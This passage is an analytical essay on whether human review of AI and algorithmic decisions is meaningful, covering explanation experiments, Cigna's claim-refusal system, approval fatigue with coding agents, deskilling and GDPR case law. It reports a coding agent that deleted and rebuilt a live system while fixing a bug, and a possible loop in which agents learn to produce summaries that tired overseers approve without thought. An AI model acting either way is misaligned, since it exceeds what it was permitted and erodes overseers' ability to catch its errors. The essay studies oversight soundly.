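The call workers in Allegheny County caught many misleading risk scores even though the tool didn't show how it had calculated them. This counts against the view that a reviewer must understand the algorithm. Green found that policies on meaningful review call for understanding both how the algorithm works and what its outputs mean, but a reviewer can know a lot about one and little about the other. The argument that review is insufficient also depends on what "understand" means, since it assumes that someone who doesn't understand an output can't reliably notice that it is wrong.

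### Four things a reviewer might understand

Decisions about food benefits are a useful example because the rules are written down. CalFresh is California's version of SNAP, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) examines 50 contested CalFresh decisions that depended on income, residency, citizenship, resources or student status. It notes that the notice sent to the applicant is often the only public justification for a decision.

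Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a student who works part-time in a warehouse, and a caseworker has to confirm the refusal. The caseworker could understand four different things, and each would help her notice a different kind of error.

| What the caseworker understands | An error it could help her notice |
|---|---|
| The case: the applicant's circumstances and the rules that apply to them | The applicant earns $900 every two weeks, or $1,950 a month. The system took this for weekly pay and recorded $3,900 a month |
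| The grounds of this output: the facts and rules behind the recommendation | The system refused the applicant as a student and overlooked an exemption for students who work enough hours |
| The system's usual errors | The file looks normal, but the system often misreads photographed payslips, so she checks the figure |
| The system's inner workings | The model gives weight to the applicant's postcode, which has no place in the rules |

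Knowing the facts of the case matters most. With the payslip, the caseworker can calculate the income herself without knowing how the system arrived at $3,900. If she knows only the grounds for the decision, she reads that an income of $3,900 is over the limit, which would be a good reason if the figure were right. In a long file, the grounds help her find the fact to check, but she still needs the payslip to check it. Knowing the system's usual errors helps her decide which files to examine more closely.

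The model's inner workings matter more to the people who maintain the system, who might find out why it misreads payslips and correct the fault for every applicant. A caseworker who knew every number inside the model would still not know how often the warehouse pays its staff. The postcode is a harder case, because the refusal could be correct under the rules even though the model reached it for a bad reason. The caseworker would probably never notice the bad reason from one file, but someone comparing refusals across districts might, without looking inside the model.

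### What explanations did in early experiments

Developers often try to help reviewers by showing them how a model works or why it produced a particular output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of showing people how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them.

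In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a model's simple formula understood it well enough to be better at guessing its predictions. But they were no better at following the model when it was right, and they were worse at correcting it when it badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the last experiment, the researchers added a note pointing out that these apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. They suspect that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartment itself.

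*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations of single outputs. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had something to contribute. Participants with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly increase that gain beyond showing participants how confident the AI was. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the benefit on right answers and the harm on wrong ones nearly cancelled out.

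### Newer experiments

Explanations written by language models are more fluent than the highlighted words in many older studies but can have a similar effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. The paper warns against taking these results as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

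In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of these answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only another AI's explanation of the answer. Their overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

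The totals are similar, but the behaviour behind them is very different. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the published accuracy and acceptance rates imply roughly these shares of wrong answers caught (*h*) and right answers rejected (*f*).

| What participants could consult | Average time for a correct judgment | Wrong answers caught (h) | Right answers rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% |
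| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| An AI's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 41% | 2% |

People who saw explanations accepted nearly all of the system's answers, which does little harm if the system is very accurate. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, these rates would leave about 5% of decisions wrong after review with explanations and about 10% after review with the full article. But the explanation group would get the lower error rate mainly by leaving the system's answers alone, so an organisation that wants errors caught would gain almost nothing from the review.

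The comparison puts explanations at a disadvantage, because the group that received them could not open the article. The researchers also told the AI to justify every answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes argued against the wrong ones. Still, many chatbot users are in a similar position when they ask for a reason and never look at the source. The explanations did the most harm when the answer was a list or a summary. For a short fact such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate.

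In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a disputed claim or do more research. They could always open the two documents behind the verdict, and some also saw a written explanation. Participants rated the documents as the most useful source whether or not they had an explanation and whether the advice was right or wrong. Those with explanations opened the documents less often, but turned to them when an explanation seemed thin or flawed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found that explanations made no significant difference to how often people accepted wrong advice.

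In an early trial of that experiment, participants were asked simply whether a claim was true, and several read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and set a time limit, partly to make participants pay attention to the system they were supposed to be judging.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

An explanation can help a reviewer if it makes an answer much easier to check than the problem is to solve. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, an explanation did not change how often people accepted a wrong answer. In harder mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation, because following a marked route takes far less effort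 than finding one. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to read, or when they earned more for being right.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a general theory that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and argues that a faithful account of the model's reasoning usually does not. Of the 29 tasks it lists from earlier studies, explanations allowed verification in five, and those were the only five in which explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone. Lending was not one of the five. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the studies' results had been published, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction would be. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers deliberately varied how hard checking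 was.

School mathematics is another task in which each step can be checked. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 students ten AI-written solutions each. Students who read the solutions as ordinary text judged 73.5% of them correctly, while students who saw the same steps as an interactive diagram judged 85.6% correctly. Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected them all would have scored 90%. Students with the diagram also found the exact faulty step more often, in 85.2% of cases compared with 66.1%, and this result is more convincing because the faulty step is hard to guess. Every group saw the solution steps, so the experiment compares ways of presenting an explanation and does not measure the benefit of having one.

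More capable models do not necessarily write explanations that are easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well readers, mostly AI models, could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's justification. The most accurate of the seven models tended to score among the lowest on this measure, chiefly because the justifications for their wrong answers were hard to fault. In a small test with 19 students, accuracy was 83.6% when they saw only the answer to a mathematics problem and 80.9% when they also saw the justification.

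Zhu and colleagues found that only adding information from elsewhere helped, such as a conflict between several attempts at the same problem or the result of an outside fact-check. Rewording the justifications or adding expressions of doubt did not help. That fits the other experiments. A justification based entirely on the answer it supports gives a reader little to test it against.

A system's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* cites research showing that language models often give reasons unconnected with what determined their output. Fok and Weld consider this largely irrelevant to whether a person decides well. If the CalFresh system points the caseworker to the right payslip, she can check the income however the model reached its answer. But whether the explanation reflects the real reason matters if the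 complaint is about that reason. An explanation that cites income when the postcode was decisive would hide what the applicant has a right to object to.

### When the AI does the analysis

Sam Relins and Daniel Birks, who wrote *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, doubt that any explanation can rescue review of general-purpose AI. A face match still leaves a police officer something of her own to judge, but a general-purpose system can write the whole assessment for her. Relins and Birks argue that checking it leads to a dilemma:

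1. To find an error in the assessment, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out herself.
2. If she already knows it, she did not need the system.
3. If she works it out, she repeats the job that the system was meant to save her.
4. The system therefore saves time only to the extent that she checks less.

They conclude that police forces cannot get the full savings from AI and still fully oversee the same work, and they would pause operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there are good ways to evaluate it.

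The maze experiments weaken step 1 because people could reject a bad route without finding a good one. In Irons and colleagues' study, people with three relevant paragraphs also checked answers faster than people with the whole article, and caught at least as many errors. Step 2 is also too strong. An officer who interviewed every witness already knows what a summary should contain, but a decent draft could still save her an hour of typing.

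A summary of witness statements shows where the dilemma does hold. A witness might identify a driver on page 12 of her statement and admit on page 140 to not wearing her glasses. If the summary reports the identification, cites page 12 and leaves out the glasses, an officer who checks every citation will find every sentence accurate. The officer can discover the omission only by reading the statement, remembering the interview or having a separate list of what the witness said.

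Omissions therefore take more work to find than false statements. The officer can catch false statements by checking each sentence in the summary, and a short summary has few. To catch omissions, she has to read the originals, however short the summary is. She is still spared the work of writing the summary, but that is much less than the system seemed to save her.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that helps lawyers check summaries of depositions, which are records of testimony given under oath before a trial. The nine depositions in the dataset average about 3,760 lines. The prototype uses AI to extract facts from the transcript, each with its page and line, and marks whether the summary covers each one fully, partly or not at all. It also checks the summary's citations. In one example, a summary mentions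 a $10 million life insurance policy, but the passage it cites gives only the amount and doesn't say that the policy was for life insurance.

A list like this would alert the officer to the missing glasses if the AI had included them. If it had not, she would know no more about them than before, and she might trust the summary more. Farzi and colleagues describe a demonstration but did not test whether lawyers who use it find more omissions.

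Relins and Birks's argument is strongest when the reader has no first-hand knowledge of the case. In their example, a supervisor reads a summary of an incident report when deciding whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The officer who attended the incident might notice in seconds that something is missing, but the supervisor has no reason to suspect it, and the summary may be all she reads.

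### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematics provides the best example of an output that a reviewer can check without understanding it. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A reviewer who cannot follow the argument can still run the Lean version through the checker to confirm that it is correct.

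This is possible because the conjecture is stated precisely in Lean, a formal language that leaves no room for interpretation, and because an independent program checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The checker does not depend on the model that produced the proof, and a persuasive style has no effect on it. Checking the proof is mechanical, even though finding it was extremely hard.

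Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician must confirm that the statement expresses the local smoothing conjecture. If a definition is wrong, Lean could accept a valid proof of something else. The mathematician therefore needs to understand what the output claims, but doesn't need to follow the proof, which Lean checks.

Most decisions about people have neither a precise statement nor an independent checker. When the bank's system rates the baker as "high risk", it may be unclear what he is at risk of, over what period and compared with whom. The bank could define the risk as default within two years, but nothing could check that on the day of the decision. A written assessment of a suspect or a family can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, and Relins and Birks point out that there is often no agreed standard for a correct one.

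A mechanical check can also miss what people care about. Relins and Birks cite a study of AI-written code in which programs that passed automated tests were often still unfit for use. The tests were precise but did not cover everything a good program needs.

Some parts of a decision about a person can be checked like a proof, without following the AI's reasoning. The CalFresh rules specify how to convert pay into monthly income, so a simple program could recalculate the warehouse worker's $1,950 from her payslip. The caseworker would still have to judge whether the payslip was genuine and whether anything relevant was missing from the file. Refusals often rest on a claim that something is missing, such as proof of address, which is harder to check than a claim that something is present. Fok and Weld note a similar limit in mazes, where a bad route does not show that no good route exists.

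### The understanding that review requires

The argument that review is insufficient assumes only that a reviewer must know what the output means for this case and what would show it to be wrong, and must be able to look for that evidence. It need not assume that reviewers must also know how the model works. The caseworker needs the benefit rules, the applicant's payslips and enough of the system's grounds to know where to look. Experience with the system's usual mistakes would help her choose which files to examine closely. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer may also need social or cultural knowledge to recognise some risks.

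This modest standard makes the argument harder to dismiss. A defender of review can fairly say that we value physicians' judgment even when they prescribe drugs whose mechanisms they could not describe in detail. But physicians can examine the patient and check for the signs of a bad reaction, which they know. An analyst who sees a score and four lines of reasons has no comparable way to check the score. A course on machine learning would not give her one, and the baker's accounts would help her much more.

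The standard is also often achievable, since the bank already has the accounts and the benefits office already has the payslips. It is harder to meet for a long AI-written summary, because evidence of an error may be anywhere in the originals. Access to 140 pages of testimony does the officer little good if she has five minutes to approve the summary.

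## What time, volume and authority do to review

In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff. The doctors' job was to approve or refuse claims. If the account is right, the way Cigna arranged their work was enough to reduce qualified people to formal validation.

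### What the software compared and what the doctors signed

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". At its centre is a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. ProPublica's reporting and Cigna's own statements point to a process like this:

1. A patient has a test, and the clinic sends Cigna a claim with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
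2. The software checks whether the list accepts that procedure for that diagnosis.
3. If it does, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If it does not, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, as a proposed refusal.
5. The director signs, and the patient receives a letter explaining that the test was not medically necessary.

This is a lookup and not machine learning, but the doctor still has to accept or reject a proposed refusal, as the analyst does with the bank's score.

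Cigna and some of its former employees disagree about what its directors do before they sign a refusal. The former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records, used no medical judgment and signed refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays and not whether the patient gets care.

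Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The result that justified the test was in his medical record, but a reviewer who never opened the record would not have seen it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor referred to his records and still gave a poor reason, so more time for review would not have guaranteed a better decision.

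### How many hours review takes

An organisation can calculate its total review time by multiplying the number of cases by the time spent on each. A doctor who works 40 hours a week has about 347 working hours in two months.

| Average time per claim | Total for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | Less than a third of one |
| 20 seconds | 1,667 hours | About 5 |
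| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | About 14 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | About 72 |

Five minutes, though not a medical standard, would let a doctor open a file and look for a test result. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim leaves almost no time for that, even in a few selected cases. If a doctor spent a full minute on one claim in every hundred, she would have 0.6 seconds for each of the others. According to ProPublica, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. That would take about 40 hours at the reported average, and nearly five years of full-time work at five minutes each.

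The reporting also suggests why Cigna did not hire 72 doctors. Former executives said that an ordinary medical refusal, which required a nurse to screen the claim and a doctor to review it, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore found it less expensive to pay claims for cheap tests without reviewing them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. An internal presentation estimated that adding it would mean refusing more than 17,800 claims a year that Cigna had been paying, and would save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than an ordinary review would have cost. On those figures, refusing the claims made financial sense only if doctors spent almost no time on each one.

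For tests like this one, Cigna went from paying claims without review to refusing them with very little, so the computer had not rushed doctors who used to review them carefully. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims the company had a right to refuse. He also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

### What the court has decided

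Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that PxDx made decisions that their insurance plans and California law reserve for doctors. They rely on ProPublica's figure of 1.2 seconds. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (31 March 2025) let part of the case continue. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that such a ruling does not settle the merits.

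The plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, since the patients themselves alleged that doctors used the system to issue refusals. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed, holding that the plan's plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a licensed physician or a competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

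Critics of formal validation can use that remark because it relies on time as evidence of who made the decision. But it depends on an allegation that Cigna denies, and no court has found that the doctors took 1.2 seconds.

Drozd found that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx, including that of Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had stated under oath that every PxDx refusal produces a distinctive letter and that these three plaintiffs had received none. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves, because they had not identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to payment.

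Cigna gave a fuller defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which both sides summarised their positions. It said the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate and would not prove a violation even if correct. According to Cigna, directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information sent with the claim, and approved a refusal only if they agreed with it. It said they could work quickly because the policies already reflected the scientific literature, and that they would reverse a refusal if an appeal supplied new information. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

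The strength of this defence depends on what the doctor is there to do. If the only question is whether two codes match, a computer can answer it reliably and a physician adds nothing by looking again. That is a reasonable argument for deciding low-cost claims by rule, but a weaker one for calling the result a doctor's judgment, because a doctor who sees only the codes cannot tell what is unusual about the patient.

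The case is still open. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent 3 million people. Both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna have until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the plaintiffs have until 15 March to reply. A second group of patients is suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut.

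### Twenty seconds for a military target

The most serious allegation of hurried review comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on a system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said it marked people as suspected militants. Officers said that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

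The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's directives. The two accounts conflict on what officers did, and the requirement for an independent examination is not evidence that analysts carried one out.

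If the officers' account is accurate, their check would stop a strike on a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not one on a man who shared a militant's name. Under time pressure, a reviewer is likely to check whatever she can see at a glance, which may have little to do with the mistakes that matter most.

### Asking permission many times

AI agents create a different problem of volume. The bank's scoring system gives the analyst one output per application, but an agent that prepares the whole loan file might ask her permission to open the baker's records, correct a figure, run a calculation and send him a letter. Each request can look harmless. But if the correction replaces his annual income with his monthly income, the agent will do the later steps correctly with the wrong number, and the letter will look routine because she has already approved the three steps before it.

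The chance of missing at least one harmful request also grows with the number a reviewer faces. Suppose she has a 90% chance of catching each one, regardless of how she does on the others. If she faces ten over several weeks, the probability that she catches them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of the coding agent's requests for permission. Anthropic connected this with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But like the bank's approval rate, this rate alone does not show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been sensible.

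Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that people oversee an agent differently as they get used to it. New users let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to have moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong. That may be a sensible use of attention, although the study doesn't establish whether they interrupted at the right moments.

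Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Signals in the Noise*. Drawing on earlier research and 14 expert interviews, they conclude that as agents prove useful, operators review their outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. They also describe a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud business, where a coding agent given a routine bug to fix deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug has approved that goal, but not every way of reaching it.

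### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that two things weaken the people who oversee agents. The first is design. A user has to pursue her own task while judging each step, keeping track of the plan and foreseeing its consequences. Meanwhile, the agent rapidly produces plans, reasoning and tool use, which developers organise around the agent's processing rather than what she needs to decide.

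Prolonged use of AI also weakens review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who delegate a task get less practice at it, and so become worse at recognising a bad result.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that training could make matters worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers then train the agent on that approval, it may produce similar summaries that are even easier to approve without thought, whether or not anyone intends this. They present this as a possible feedback loop and do not measure it.

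Their evidence is better for the first claim than for the second, the loss of ability. For the first, they cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. For the second, they rely partly on people's own reports and on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay with AI differs from checking its work. A person who reviews outputs closely every day might get better at spotting errors, so it matters whether she is exercising judgment or only approving.

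Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's figures on interruptions give the objection some support, at least among people who write software. The reply is stronger for occasional users who lack expertise in the task and seldom find out what went wrong.

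### The ironies of automation

The idea that automation weakens the people who supervise it long predates AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial plants and aircraft in which machines did most of the work. Designers had automated these jobs partly because they thought operators were unreliable. Yet they left the operators with the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

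Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to monitor an automated system or to take over when it fails. They cannot stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens. When a highly reliable system does fail, they have to handle an unusual situation, which takes skills they have had little chance to develop or practise. And if designers chose the machine because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator may be unable to check those decisions as the machine makes them.

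The pilots of Air France Flight 447 largely fit this description, but one crash cannot show how much skill people lose or how quickly.

Budzyń and colleagues tried to measure such a loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, but the doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

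| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in unassisted examinations fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. Bainbridge's argument would predict this if doctors had come to depend on the AI to point out growths. The decline matters to patients because a missed adenoma can develop into cancer.

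But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Detection was lower with AI in the second period than without it in the first, which is surprising if the AI helped and the only other change was a loss of skill. A heavier workload or healthier patients could explain part of both declines.

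The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not whether they noticed its mistakes. The two abilities probably overlap, since a doctor who no longer searches the whole image will struggle to find a growth that the AI missed. Even so, the study is an early warning, but it does not establish that reviewing AI outputs destroys the ability to review them.

The greater risk for the bank may lie with future analysts. Its current analyst learned to read accounts before the score existed and may keep much of that skill. Someone who joins later and only confirms scores could have five years' experience without ever having assessed a business unaided.

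### Targets and the cost of disagreeing

A reviewer with enough skill and time can still have good reasons to agree with the system. Managers create some of these reasons by choosing what to count. ProPublica reports that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. A doctor who opened files would have fallen behind her colleagues on that measure, whether or not Cigna penalized her for it. Her mistakes would have been much harder to see than her case count, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

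A target can also be tied directly to the system's output. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

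Such a target leaves little freedom, even if it applies only to the total. Suppose a case manager has ten patients with projected stays of 20 days each. Her total is 200 days, so a 1% margin gives her two days. If one patient needs five extra days, she can approve them only by taking at least three days from the others. She is formally free to depart from any single projection, but her employer has made it nearly impossible for her to conclude that the projections are generally too short.

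The families suing UnitedHealth allege that about 90% of the refusals patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure can't be applied to all refusals, though it is often quoted as the tool's error rate. The low appeal rate helps explain how a target like this could last. If hardly anyone appeals, staff are far more likely to hear about a missed target than about a wrongful refusal.

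The person who gives an AI agent permission to act is usually also the person who wants the work finished, so she has an incentive to approve because each refusal delays her. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi regard this as a conflict of interest and would separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when an output is approved.

Organisations also discourage overrides when they ask for reasons only from people who disagree. Allegheny County, for example, required a supervisor's approval to drop a mandatory case but not to investigate it. Suppose the bank's analyst has eight hours to review 60 files, or eight minutes per file. Confirming a score takes one click, but overriding it requires a written justification that takes 20 minutes, so each error she corrects leaves her less time to find others. If she overrides six scores, she spends two hours writing and has only six minutes to examine each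 file.

There is a case for asking anyway. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions when they departed from the tool, and having to write down a reason might have stopped some of them. Whether the burden helps depends on which overrides it discourages. Earlier figures described a reviewer who catches 30% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 1% of right ones. Suppose that a duty to justify overrides halves the first rate to 15% and cuts the second to 0.2%. Over 10,000 cases, the results would be:

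| | System wrong in 2% of cases | System wrong in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors when overriding is easy | 238 | 790 |
| Errors when overriding needs a justification | 190 | 868 |

With the better system, the burden prevents more bad overrides than good ones, which makes review slightly useful. With the worse system, the burden leaves 78 more people with a wrong decision. A bank that doesn't know how often its system is wrong can't tell which effect the burden will have.

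## Can law tell real review from a signature?

The analyst's signature changes the baker's legal position even if she never opened his accounts. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the bank may let a system refuse him by itself only in limited circumstances, but those limits don't apply if a person makes the decision. Someone has to establish whether the analyst or the system made the decision, and most of the evidence is in the bank's files.

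### The loophole in "solely"

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. An organisation must have made a decision about a person, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

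The second condition has a loophole. If it is read literally, one click by the analyst means that the automated score was not the only basis for the refusal, so the restrictions no longer apply. The bank would then have more obligations to the baker if it admitted that a machine had refused him than if it paid someone to press a button.

In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's data protection authorities, rejected the literal reading. It wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". It also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. The European Commission later tried to change that second reading, in a dispute that does not affect the word "solely". In October 2026, Rijo still described the original article as the rule in force.

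### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with another way around Article 22 in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to lenders, and that the lenders made the decisions.

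The court disagreed, for these reasons:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning, which can include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically, from personal data.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.
4. Article 22 therefore covers the score if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

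The court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under these rules, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The ruling makes the signature of the lender's employee less important, because a bureau whose score determines the outcome has to comply with Article 22 itself. But the court set no figure for "strongly", and a lender's refusal rate could not show whether it relied strongly on the score, since staff who read every file may agree with an accurate score as often as staff who click without reading.

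In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the same court ruled that organisations that automate a decision must explain to the people affected the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that claims trade secrecy must submit that claim to the competent authority or court instead of just refusing to answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

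That helps people when the decision-maker admits that the decision was automated. If the bank says its analyst decided, it can reply that there is no automated decision to explain. The baker might then need the information to prove that he was entitled to it.

### Four Uber drivers

Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their contracts and their income from the app. *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling of 4 April 2023, describes the procedure Uber relied on in its defence. Software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

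On paper, that check is stricter than the one the baker gets, with two reviewers and a written duty to look beyond the output. The court still found that three of the four deactivations were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the results, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, adds that the team worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown its checks to be much more than symbolic.

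The court treated the fourth driver differently. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed it, so the court found human involvement plausible enough. An interview is better evidence than a protocol because it shows that a person did something in this case, and the driver could have given the interviewer information the software didn't have. It is not conclusive, since the interviewer may have had no power to change the result or no intention of doing so.

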